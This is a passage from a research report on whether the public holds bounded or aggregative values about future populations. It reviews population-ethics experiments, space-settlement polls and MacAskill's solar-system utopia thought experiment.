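We cannot infer how people value lives in the far future from surveys about nearer dates. Two of the curves that roughly fit the answers to Cropper and colleagues' survey at 100 years give very different results at 500. With a constant discount rate of 3.8%, one life now is worth about 180 million lives in 500 years, but with the slowly falling rate it is worth about 140. Even the list of 50 generations covers only about a millionth of the billion years for which Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable.

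## Do people think a larger happy population is better?

People can care about every future generation without thinking it would be good for those generations to be large. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The second half expresses the *intuition of neutrality*, the view that adding a person with a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. Many who accept it still think that adding a person with a miserable life makes the world worse, a combination known as the *asymmetry*. If the public agreed with Narveson, they would not think it a loss in itself that trillions of happy people never come to exist.

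Totalism implies that each of those lives would have made the world better. It also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a large population of excellent ones. Someone can reject both neutrality and the Repugnant Conclusion, for example by caring about the average as well as the total.

Most of the evidence on what the public thinks comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with Americans recruited online. The abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the nine samples add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Two experts assessed the paper in 2025 for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, and their criticisms concern several of the results.

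### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

The first experiment (474 people) described a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each tortured one. Other participants imagined that everyone alternated between the two feelings, and said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

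People are less willing to make this trade when they have to act. In a small pilot study, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would be enough. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people demanded more happiness when they had to push a button to create the world than when they only judged its value.

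The second experiment (356 people) introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with 0 as neutral. Participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when the happiness and unhappiness were both extreme, and 65% when both were mild. Their answers in the two mixed cases show that they did little arithmetic. When the happy people were extremely happy and the rest mildly unhappy, participants wanted 62% to be happy. If "mild" means a level of 1, as the scale suggested, about 1% would be enough for a positive total, because one person at +100 outweighs 99 people at −1. Even if participants took "mild" to mean 20, about 17% would be enough.

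Participants may have demanded so much happiness because torture seems more intense than falling in love. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore told 278 people that the good and bad feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to 62% for people and 60% for time. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, weighing happiness and suffering equally. The Unjournal's second evaluator, an anonymous economist, objects to describing such results as what "people believe", because an average of different moral positions may not match any one person's view.

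The first evaluator, Stijn Bruers, doubts that these experiments show a greater concern with suffering. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), he finds some of the paper's results apparently contradictory and thinks the paper overlooks one possible explanation. He suggests also asking what percentages would make the world negative overall, according to David Reinstein's summary for The Unjournal. Someone might want 60% of people to be happy before calling a world positive and 60% to be unhappy before calling it negative, and be unsure in between. That person treats happiness and suffering alike, but her answers in these experiments would suggest that she gives more weight to suffering.

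### Does one more happy person make the world better?

Caviola and colleagues tested neutrality by asking 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of one million neutral people. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding someone at +100 averaged 5.06, and adding someone at −100 averaged 3.08. These averages are 1.07 standard deviations above the midpoint and 0.75 below it. Participants rated even the addition of a neutral person as a slight improvement (4.23).

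A follow-up with 369 people compared an empty world with one that already held 10 billion neutral people.

| Person added | To an empty world | To 10 billion neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| Happy (+100) | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Unhappy (−100) | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The best evidence against neutrality is the high rating participants gave to adding a happy person to an empty world, where she couldn't benefit anyone else. In the first of these experiments, they could have been thinking of the good she does for her neighbours. Participants also rated adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad, which conflicts with the asymmetry. Fewer than 2% of participants said that the question made no sense or that they couldn't answer it.

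An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75% of respondents thought it mattered morally if the child's life would be full of happiness, and also if it would be full of suffering. Just 15% thought only the suffering mattered. But Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on the other options they are given. A participant who favors adding one happy person might change her mind after seeing that the same principle, applied repeatedly, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

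It is hard to tell whether the lower rating for the crowded world reflects diminishing value, because the 10 billion people already there were all at level 0, so both worlds began with a total happiness of zero. Forethought's bounded total utilitarianism applies a levelling-off curve to the sum of wellbeing, so on that view the new person adds the same value to each world. An averagist would see a huge difference, because one person at +100 makes the average 100 in an empty world but raises it by only a hundred-millionth of a point among 10 billion. Participants may also have judged the newcomer as a proportion of the population, much as students did with refugees in camps of different sizes.

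### Ten thousand, ten million or ten billion

People who welcome one more happy person may not want billions more. In a 2017 study by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, respondents ranked six populations that had either 10 billion people or "many more", with bad, good or excellent lives. When lives were excellent, 46% ranked the larger population above the smaller one, and 35% did so when lives were good. When lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size at every level of happiness, as someone who cared only about average happiness would be. Subtracting them and the 46% leaves at most 42% who may have thought that more people with excellent lives would be worse.

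Some of Spears's respondents wrote that they were worried about overpopulation, so their rankings partly reflect what they expected a larger population to do to the planet. Caviola and colleagues tried to remove this worry in their sixth experiment by telling 789 people about civilisations that would last for millions of years on several Earth-like planets, with no overpopulation, environmental damage or shortage of resources. Everyone in a civilisation was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants compared two civilisations, one of which had ten times as many people alive at any time, and rated which they would prefer to come into existence. The table shows average answers from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

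| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

A strict averagist would answer 4 every time. Overall, participants leaned towards more happy people (by 0.23 standard deviations) and much more strongly towards fewer unhappy people (by 0.91). But the preference for more happy people shrank as the numbers grew, and at the largest sizes it reversed slightly but significantly.

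If people valued population size linearly, going from 1 billion to 10 billion happy people would be a million times as great an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If they valued it logarithmically, the two steps would be about equally good. If their values followed a saturating curve that reached half its limit at a few million people, the step from 1 billion to 10 billion would add almost nothing. The falling answers are closest to this last case, but a saturating curve never turns down, so people with such values would have no reason to prefer 1 billion happy people to 10 billion.

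The answers about neutral lives help to explain the reversal. Neutral people add nothing to total happiness, yet participants preferred 10,000 of them to 1,000, and 1 billion to 10 billion. Participants apparently liked populations of a moderate size for reasons unrelated to happiness. Subtracting the neutral answers from the happy ones leaves a preference of 0.47 points for the larger happy population at the smallest sizes, 0.35 at the middle sizes and 0.23 at the largest. The subtraction is rough, partly because people in the unhappy condition also answered the neutral questions. Still, happiness seems to have counted in favour of the larger population even at 10 billion, but something else counted against it. Several participants wrote that they worried about overcrowding, despite the extra planets.

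Caviola and colleagues also asked for the ideal number of people in such a civilisation. The median answer was 1.5 million for happy people. Taken literally, this would mean that the world's population is already over 5,000 times too large. The median for unhappy people was 100, although the ideal number would seem to be zero. The researchers suggest that some participants wanted humanity to continue for its own sake.

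### Would people give up a higher average for a larger total?

The next experiment (825 people) held total happiness constant. Participants chose between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40, or between the same numbers in millions or billions. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier population, with an average of 2.28 on a scale where 1 was a strong preference for it. When the populations were unhappy, participants preferred the higher average about as strongly, favoring 6,000 people at −40 over 4,000 at −60. The paper reports an effect size of 2.34 for the unhappy populations, but its other statistics imply about 1.5. Since the totals were equal, a totalist had no reason to choose either option, and even a slight concern for the average could determine which one a participant preferred.

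Only 47% of participants said the totals were equal when asked, and about 30% could calculate them. The anonymous evaluator sees this as a reason to doubt that the answers express moral intuitions. However, participants who answered all these questions correctly also preferred a higher average.

In the eighth experiment, one population had the better total happiness and the other had the better average. The researchers asked 461 people whether it would be better for a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 to come into existence or a much larger one at a lower level. Other participants judged the same populations with the signs reversed. Half of them were told to follow their gut reaction and half to think "long and hard". In the table, answers above 4 favour the population with the better total, and answers below 4 favour the one with the better average.

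| Larger population | Its total, compared with 1,000 at 100 | Happy, intuition | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, intuition | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
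| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Participants would accept a fall in happiness from 100 to 90 for a hundred times as many people. Caviola and colleagues describe them as roughly indifferent when happiness fell to 70. But the answers in that case had a standard deviation of about 2.1, slightly more than if they had been spread evenly across the 1-to-7 scale. Many participants must have had a firm preference one way or the other, and the average near 4 mostly reflects their disagreement.

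At level 50, a 10,000-fold increase in the number of happy people, from 100,000 to a billion, raised the average answer by less than 0.3 points. The same increase in the number of unhappy people moved answers by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The researchers suggest that people have a minimum acceptable average somewhere above 50, and that no increase in numbers can make up for falling below it. Parfit's preferred view, on which no number of much poorer lives outweighs enough excellent ones, would also fit the pattern.

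Some participants may have underestimated how good a life at +50 is. The scale put it halfway between neutral and the best bliss imaginable, far above a life barely worth living. But 96 of the 622 people recruited thought that level 0 meant extreme unhappiness. That would make 50 about neutral, and a billion such lives may be worth nothing. The researchers excluded these people, and including them didn't change the pattern, but participants who knew what 0 meant could still have thought of 50 as mediocre.

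### Adding people to a miserable world

The final experiment asked 482 people to compare two civilisations. One had 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100. The other had those same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, who lived so far away that the two groups would never meet. Participants tended to say that the second would be better because its average happiness was −95 instead of −100, although it contained nearly twice as much suffering. On a scale reverse-scored so that 1 favours the better average and 7 the better total, their mean answers were 3.30 with intuition and 3.65 with reflection. When the additional people were at −10, the mean answers were 2.27 and 2.46.

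Participants judged happy populations in a similar way. They preferred 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 to the same population with another 1,000 at +10 (2.71 when relying on intuition and 3.39 when reflecting). When the extra people were at +90, they slightly preferred the larger population. Few consistently chose the strongest averagist or totalist answer. Depending on how happy or unhappy the extra people were, 17% to 40% chose the strongest averagist answer and 7% to 16% chose the strongest totalist one.

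Participants who preferred the civilisation with more suffering people probably did not want to create those people. They were comparing two whole civilisations, and a natural way to do that is to ask which would be better to be born into. A random inhabitant of the second civilisation has an even chance of avoiding the worst level. Caviola and colleagues propose a related explanation, that people imagine the happiness and suffering as parts of one person's life, so the number of people does not matter.

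When asked in general terms, participants said it was bad to add unhappy people who were less unhappy than the average (3.31, where 4 is neutral) and good to add happy people who were less happy than the average (4.85). Of those who judged unhappy populations, 35% gave a totalist answer to the general question but leaned towards the average in the concrete cases.

### Does reflection favour totals?

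In both experiments that compared the two instructions, participants told to reflect gave more weight to totals than those told to go with their gut. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers. In the final experiment, the shift was statistically significant for happy populations but not for unhappy ones. In the eighth experiment, participants told to reflect still leaned towards 1,000 people at +100 over a billion at +50. The instructions may have encouraged some of the change, since they warned participants against following a first reaction "blindly".

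The shift is still one of the more trustworthy results. The anonymous evaluator points out that participants had no experience choosing between populations and may have reported social norms or whatever answer seemed appropriate. That could distort the average answer in every group, but it should not affect the difference between groups that saw the same question with different instructions.

Philosophers try to resolve conflicts between a principle and a judgment about a concrete case by revising one or the other, and other people may not side with the principle. In *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, Schönegger and Grodeck (2022) studied how people handle such conflicts. They let 600 people endorse any number of principles about population ethics, then had them judge specific populations. The title of the published version, *Concrete Over Abstract*, suggests that participants tended to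 favour their judgments of the cases. If so, a participant who learned that her preference for the higher average conflicted with her principles might give up the principles.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may also favour averages because totals are harder to work out. An experiment that calculated the totals for participants found many more totalists. In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) had 115 British adults divide a budget between two groups, whose health ranged from 0 to 100. In 12 of the rounds, one group of millions of people did not yet exist, and participants decided whether it should. The screen displayed the average, total and minimum health as they adjusted the budget. They brought the new group into existence 56% of the time, even though anything they gave it would reduce the existing group's share.

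Allanson and Robson modelled each person's choices with the formula

W = N^β × (h − τ).

N is the number of people, and h is their health, adjusted down for inequality. The threshold τ is the level of health below which adding a person makes things worse. If β is 1, the value of a population is proportional to its size, and if β is 0, only the average matters. A β of one half gives the square-root curve. Among the 79 people whose choices the model could describe better than chance, 63% had a β of 1, 22% had a β of 0, and the rest had values in between.

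Of the 79, 54% had a threshold above zero. The model predicts that 53% would reject the Repugnant Conclusion however many people with a health of 1 were added, though nobody was asked about it. In the formula, a person with a β of 1 rejects it only if 1 is at or below her threshold. She can still think that each additional person with a health of 50 makes the world better by the same amount, without limit. Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore compatible with aggregative values.

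We also can't use the estimates to tell whether value has a ceiling, because the formula has value growing without limit as N increases whenever β is above 0 and h is above τ. And creating the second group multiplied the population by six at most. Over such a short range, a saturating curve that reaches half its limit at a billion people would be practically indistinguishable from a straight line.

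### More is better, but by how much?

People in these studies generally welcomed an extra happy person and preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000. But this doesn't show that they value populations in proportion to their size. Neither the rating scales nor the question about extinction measured how many times better participants thought the larger population was. Researchers could measure this with gambles. Someone who thinks 10 billion happy people are ten times as good as 1 billion should prefer a 20% chance of 10 billion, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of 1 billion. Someone who thinks 10 billion are only 1% better should refuse the gamble even if the chance were 90%.

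The populations were also small by the standards of the debate. Caviola and colleagues' largest civilisation had 10 billion people at a time for millions of years. At a century per life, that is about 10¹⁴ lives in each million years, while the estimate for a humanity that settles the stars is 10³². Even if the value people assign to a larger population is still rising at the first number, it could level off long before the second. The slight preference for 1 billion people over 10 billion may also reflect concern about crowding more than any limit on the value of happy lives.

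## Do people want humanity to settle space, and would they mind losing most of it?

Humanity could reach the largest populations in this debate only by living around other stars. Pollsters often ask Americans about space, but mostly about astronauts and budgets. People may support space travel because they enjoy discovery, feel proud when their country does something difficult, or want a second home for humanity in case a disaster destroys the first. They may also think a galaxy of happy people would be better than a single planet of them, even if the planet were perfectly safe. Only this last reason depends on aggregative values. A backup requires just a few settlements that can survive without Earth, and the millionth would add almost no safety.

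### Exploring Mars and living there

Most Americans favour sending astronauts to explore the Moon and Mars. When CBS News (2025) and the polling company YouGov asked 2,404 adults in June 2025, "Would you favor or oppose the United States sending astronauts to explore Mars?", 65% were in favour. Slightly more (67%) favoured exploring the Moon again. About three-quarters thought the space programme contributes at least something to national pride, and a similar share said the same about useful scientific advances, but neither benefit requires settling another planet.

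People can approve of space exploration without considering it important. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey from May and June 2023 that asked 10,329 US adults to rate priorities for NASA. Respondents could call any number of goals a top priority, but only 12% gave that rating to sending astronauts to explore the Moon and 11% to sending them to Mars, compared with 60% for monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth. Another 45% considered each kind of mission important but a lower priority. The goal closest to settlement was "searching for life and planets that could support life", and the share who called it a top priority fell from 31% in 2018 to 16% in 2023.

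This combination of goodwill and low priority is not new. NASA has been popular for decades, but its priorities have often differed from the public's, according to The Conversation's *Most Americans support NASA but don’t think it should prioritize sending people*. Enthusiasm is also lower when a question mentions cost. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission flew astronauts around the Moon, and 58% of the 1,098 adult citizens in YouGov's *This poll is over the moon* said they liked or loved it. Only 48% said space missions are a good use of taxpayer money, and 30% said they are not.

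None of these questions mentioned a backup against extinction. The high priority that people gave to asteroids suggests that they care about at least one possible catastrophe, but watching for asteroids protects Earth rather than giving humanity a second home. Someone who wanted to protect humanity from extinction could sensibly start with asteroids and leave Mars for later. We therefore can't tell whether people accept the backup argument from their support for exploring Mars or the low priority they gave to Mars missions.

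Most Americans don't want to settle Mars themselves. *Go to Mars Crosstabs*, another YouGov survey, asked 1,312 adults to imagine that they could travel there safely and be among the first to live in a colony for the rest of their lives. When asked "Would you want to live on Mars in a colony?", 25% said yes and 62% said no. In the youngest of three age groups, 45% said yes, compared with 11% in the oldest. But this question only covers what people want for themselves, and someone who would hate to leave her family for Mars may still be glad that others will live there.

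Other pollsters have asked what people expect. In the Pew survey, 34% thought that people would definitely or probably build long-term colonies on other planets by 2073, almost the same share as in 2018. In Napolitan News Service's *Colonies on the Moon or Mars in 50 Years?* (2026), 35% of voters considered such colonies at least somewhat likely. YouGov (2023) found that 43% thought it at least somewhat likely that some people would be living permanently on the Moon or another planet by 2073. These forecasts don't show whether respondents want settlement, since people can expect it with hope or with dread. But they do suggest that many respondents think of settlement as science fiction and have had little reason to form an opinion about it.

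An informal survey of Americans comes closest to asking whether settlement would be good. The post *my hobby running deranged surveys*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that 37% favoured space colonisation and 16% opposed it, which leaves nearly half undecided. It gives the same figures for making other planets habitable, so one pair may be a copying error. The survey was run through a commercial polling service, which the post does not name because the service's terms forbid customers from publishing results under its name.

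The lukewarm support may have little to do with space. When the same author asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, only 39% were in favour. People may distrust any sweeping improvement that a stranger describes in a sentence. But when the question was about their own lives rather than everyone's, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health.

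### Life spreading into the cosmos

A 2017 online poll included a section that went beyond the Moon and Mars, headed "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take the poll, which accompanied the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which ran the poll on its website. Most of the questions were about artificial intelligence far beyond the human level, such as whether people want it and who should control it.

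The respondents chose to take part, so their answers cannot represent public opinion, however many there were. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says that the survey drew over 50,000 people and mentions "high engagement from our readers". Those readers had come to the website of an organisation that hopes technology will help life to flourish, and many had presumably heard of a book that treats the spread of life through the universe as a serious possibility.

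Answers to the question would be hard to interpret even with a representative sample. People might say yes because they want a backup for Earth, because they like adventure, or because they believe each new inhabited world makes the universe better. They might take "life" to mean human beings, machines or forests. Someone who wanted life to reach ten stars would also give the same answer as someone who wanted it to reach all of them.

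Opposition to space settlement is also hard to interpret. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some environmentalists, and some people whose main concern is suffering, might regard widespread settlement as a catastrophe in itself. On this view, the best future could keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone with this view would be pleased if humanity lost its chance to settle other stars, whereas someone with low bounded values would just not mind.

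The national polls cannot separate bounded from aggregative values for a simpler reason. They concern the Moon and Mars, which are both in our solar system, and the Sun is only one of roughly 10²² stars that humanity might reach. Even if every American wanted a city on Mars, they could all still think that a flourishing solar system was enough.

### A utopia around one star

In March 2025, William MacAskill described a future in which a very large population lives extremely well but civilisation never leaves the solar system. He presented it at Existential Choices, an online symposium on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. People in this future can do almost anything that does not harm others, they have complete scientific understanding, war has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Their civilisation ends in about five billion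 years, when the Sun leaves its red giant phase.

A civilisation that used every reachable star could be more than 10²² times as large as a utopia confined to the solar system. If value is linear in resources, the solar-system utopia achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. On the definition that uses gambles, we should then give up a guaranteed solar-system utopia for a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around all the stars, with near-term extinction if the gamble fails. MacAskill found this conclusion wild and thought it the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He took his reaction to be the common-sense one, but it was his own moral intuition and he had not surveyed anyone.

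People might refuse that gamble only because they distrust minuscule probabilities. When another participant raised this possibility, MacAskill offered a less extreme choice between the solar-system utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. Gambling still seemed wrong to him, although on a linear view, the gamble has twice the expected value of the certain utopia.

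The table applies the four curves from the beginning of the report to both examples, with resources measured in solar systems and k = 1 for the saturating curve. The certain utopia counts as one well-used solar system.

| Shape of value | Share of possible value in the utopia | Worth of the 10% gamble, if the certain utopia is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 2.00 |
| Square root | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.45 |
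| Logarithmic | 1.4% | 0.44 |
| Saturating | 50% | 0.19 |

Everyone except the person with linear values refuses the 10% gamble, but only one of the three who refuse has a ceiling on value. For anyone who shares MacAskill's reaction, his second example is therefore good evidence against linear values, but not evidence for a bound. Testing for a bound would require better odds and larger prizes. Offered a 10% chance of a perfect society around every reachable star, the person with logarithmic values would accept and the person with saturating values would refuse. The result also depends on the unit. If logarithmic value counts people instead of solar systems, with a hundred billion people in each system, the utopia's value rises from 1.4% to about a third of the larger prize's value, and both would refuse.

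Another participant suggested that value could have an upper bound that still leaves room for futures many orders of magnitude better than ours. MacAskill agreed that this was possible in principle, but he thought people who accept a bound do so because of common-sense intuitions like the one about the solar system. They think the solar-system utopia is already close to ideal, so in his view it would provide more than half of the maximum possible value. On the saturating curve, k would then have to be less than one solar system. All the other stars together would add less value than the first, and losing 99% of them would make practically no difference.

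It would be strange if morality had a limit at about the size of our solar system. One participant objected that it would be weird to discover that 10¹² people are wonderful and any more add nothing. MacAskill himself said that views on which value diminishes face serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about. Valuing variety would make a limit less arbitrary. If the trillionth trillion lives are nearly identical to earlier ones, and repetition adds little, value could level off as new kinds of good life run out, though not necessarily within one solar system.

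The gambles also endanger living people. Near-term extinction would kill everyone alive, while in the utopia they and their families would continue. One participant said this continuity was a large part of the utopia's appeal. A person could therefore refuse both gambles out of loyalty to living people and still think that 20 utopias would be 20 times as good as one if creating them required no risk.

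### Do people fail to register the scale?

MacAskill later gave reasons to distrust his own intuition. In August 2025, he and Moorhouse considered a similar utopia with a hundred billion people alive at any time. They admitted that it is not intuitively obvious that this would fall far short of what humanity could achieve, but concluded that it probably would. One reason is that people imagining an ideal future may not fully account for how large it could be. A galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times as valuable as a future confined to our solar system.

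This explanation is plausible. If a hundred billion people were alive at any time for five billion years, and each lived a century, there would be 5 × 10¹⁸ lives, 500 times Bostrom's cautious estimate for the whole human future. Nobody can picture that many people. Someone who tries will probably imagine a pleasant city or a happy family, and would probably imagine the same thing if the number were 10²² times as large, just as respondents may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird whatever the total.

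Moorhouse and MacAskill say the suggestion "could be" true, and they give no experiment in which people judge futures of different sizes. The account also has to explain MacAskill's own reaction. He built his example gamble around a factor of 10²², so he had not overlooked the size of the alternative. He may have failed to feel how large it is, but his rejection of the linear verdict doesn't show this, because bounded values would also lead him to reject it.

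Their other psychological argument uses an analogy with the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to adapt to improvements and then want more. People think life would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, but when they get it they notice what is still missing. A utopia that seems almost ideal to us might likewise look mediocre to people who had lived in it for a while.

The treadmill may explain why people underestimate how good an individual life could become, but it explains less well why they would underestimate the value of having more people. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves warn that a future could lose most of its possible value without making its inhabitants discontented. The citizens of the solar-system utopia might always want better music and deeper friendships but never want another 10²² solar systems of strangers. In that case, a totalist would say that they had missed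 a moral fact, and someone with bounded values would disagree.

### What a ceiling implies about suffering

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that an excellent future is not easy to achieve on most bounded views. They call a view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best one on that view, and *fussy* if few do. Linear views are fussy because coming close to the best future requires humanity to use almost all the available resources in almost exactly the best way. Bounded views that are linear in practice are fussy for the same reason. The only easygoing views left are those that set a low bound on the value humanity itself adds, like the one MacAskill drew from the solar-system case.

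Such a view can combine good and bad in two ways. Let G be the amount of good and B the amount of bad, both measured in solar systems. If the view applies a ceiling to each *separately*, we could write

V = G/(G + 1) − B/(B + 1).

The solar-system utopia has G = 1 and B = 0, so its value is 0.5. Now suppose humanity settles all 10²² star systems, and all are wonderful except one, which is as bad as the utopia is good. The good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so the total is again 0.5, and humanity would have gained nothing by settling the rest of the reachable universe. If 1% were bad, the value would be practically zero, the same as extinction.

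Someone with these values would have a reason to prefer losing most of space. A small civilisation can perhaps ensure that nobody's life is terrible, but across 10²² star systems even a tiny rate of failure would produce a great deal of misery. The view becomes even fussier if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider plausible.

A bounded view can instead subtract the bad from the good *jointly* and apply the ceiling to what remains:

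V = (G − B)/(G − B + 1), as long as G is at least B.

A universe in which 1% of the star systems are bad then has a value of almost 1, so this view is easygoing. But it gives implausible results when good and bad nearly cancel out. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, and one utopia around a single star. The total value is zero without that star and 0.5 with it. It seems absurd that one solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one while a million galaxies of misery remain.

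"No Easy Eutopia" concludes that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible group. Its argument is about which theories of value are coherent, and most people have never had to choose between the two formulas. If a survey respondent says that one happy solar system is enough, we still don't know what she would think of a universe with a little suffering in it.

Wasting resources matters less if value has a ceiling. A civilisation might use its resources badly without creating any suffering, for example by building dull worlds instead of wonderful ones. If it achieves a billionth of the best possible value per star, it loses nearly everything on a linear view. On the saturating curve with k = 1, it could still make up for poor quality with quantity. Even with 1% of the stars, it would achieve as much good as 10¹¹ well-used solar systems, more than enough to come close to the limit.

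Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what someone should do if she cannot decide between the views. In their example, she gives equal credence to a linear view and two bounded ones, and sets extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1 on all three. If the utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, its average value is about 0.53, so she should prefer a guarantee of the utopia to a 50% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise.

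But the result of that calculation depends mostly on the choice of scale. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity can affect is more than a billion times as large as they had thought. If the best achievable future always counts as 1, this discovery should have cut the weight of the linear view in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that absurd, because finding more space shouldn't make us give less weight to views on which space matters. On the methods they find more plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded views, so the linear view tends to drive such decisions.

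### What people say about losing 90% of it

Researchers do not seem to have published any survey or experiment on how bad people think it would be to lose 90% or 99.9% of the space humanity could reach. The polls cover the Moon and Mars, the 2017 question did not specify amounts, and the solar-system utopia is a thought experiment. The largest civilisations in the population studies had 10 billion people at a time on several planets, which is less than one solar system's worth by Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure.

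Such a study would be cheap to run but easy to get wrong. Suppose participants rate each loss on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 100 (extinction). The table shows how people with each kind of values should answer if they start with 10²² solar systems and k = 1.

| Shape of value | Losing 90% of reachable space | Losing 99.9% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90 | 99.9 |
| Square root | 68 | 97 |
| Logarithmic | 4.5 | 14 |
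| Saturating | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

People at both extremes would look insensitive to scope. Someone with linear values should say that losing 99.9% is only about a tenth worse than losing 90%, because the smaller loss already removes most of the value. Someone with saturating values should also see hardly any difference. A researcher who asked only whether the larger loss is worse, or who left out extinction as a point of comparison, could not tell these two people apart, so the level of the ratings matters more than the change between them.

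Researchers would also have to tell participants that everyone alive survives and lives well in every version, so that the answers do not reflect fear of death. They would have to specify that the lost region stays empty, since losing it to another group would raise questions of fairness and rivalry. They would also have to say how many happy lives the region could have held, because a participant who thinks of space as rock and darkness may not mind losing 99.9% of it, but could still be appalled to learn that those stars might have supported trillions of happy people.

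## Do the findings fit bounded or aggregative values?

People offer hardly more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. They prefer 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but not 10 billion to 1 billion. Both results could reflect a ceiling on value, but they also have four other possible explanations. People may have linear values and misjudge large numbers. They may value each additional bird or person less, without the total ever reaching a limit. They may judge by the share of a group that benefits, whatever the group's size. Or they may have no stable view of how value changes with amount, and construct an answer when asked.

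The table compares what each hypothesis predicts with what people said. It applies diminishing and bounded value to everything that exists, such as all the birds on a migration route, because a value for the whole future would have to apply to everything too.

| Hypothesis | Payments | Lives | Extinction | Population size | Space (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values, misjudged numbers | Proportional once people grasp the numbers, within a budget (partly) | Saving more people wins when the numbers are clear (partly) | Uniquely bad once people consider a long future (partly) | A larger happy population is always much better (disagrees) | Losing 99% is nearly as bad as extinction |
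| Diminishing, no limit | Nearly proportional, within a budget (disagrees) | Deaths in ordinary disasters count almost equally (disagrees) | Either step may be larger (agrees) | Larger is always better, by less each time (partly) | Depends on how steep the curve is |
| Bounded | Nearly proportional, within a budget (disagrees) | Deaths in ordinary disasters count almost equally (disagrees) | Either step may be larger (agrees) | Larger is always better, but barely so near the limit (partly) | Losing 99% may hardly matter |
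| Judged by proportion | Flat if each programme saves every bird at risk (agrees) | Saving a larger share wins (partly) | The step to 80% dead is larger (partly) | Only the average matters (partly) | Losing 99% is a 99% loss |
| Constructed answers | Flat, and easily moved by context (agrees) | Changes when people see options together (agrees) | Changes with the description (agrees) | Principles and cases conflict (agrees) | Depends on the wording |

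The hypothesis that people construct their answers when asked fits all four tested columns. This is weak evidence for it, because the hypothesis allows almost any answer and few results could count against it. The extinction results don't show whether people's values are linear or bounded, because people with either kind of values could find either step larger, depending on the future they expect.

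One survey result suggests that people's judgments about extinction depend little on adding up lives. In their first survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to neutral, and answers correlated only weakly (0.22) with how bad people thought extinction would be. The answers account for about 5% of the variation in those extinction judgments (0.22 squared), while people's expectations of the future account for 26%.

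### Why flat payments are not evidence of a ceiling

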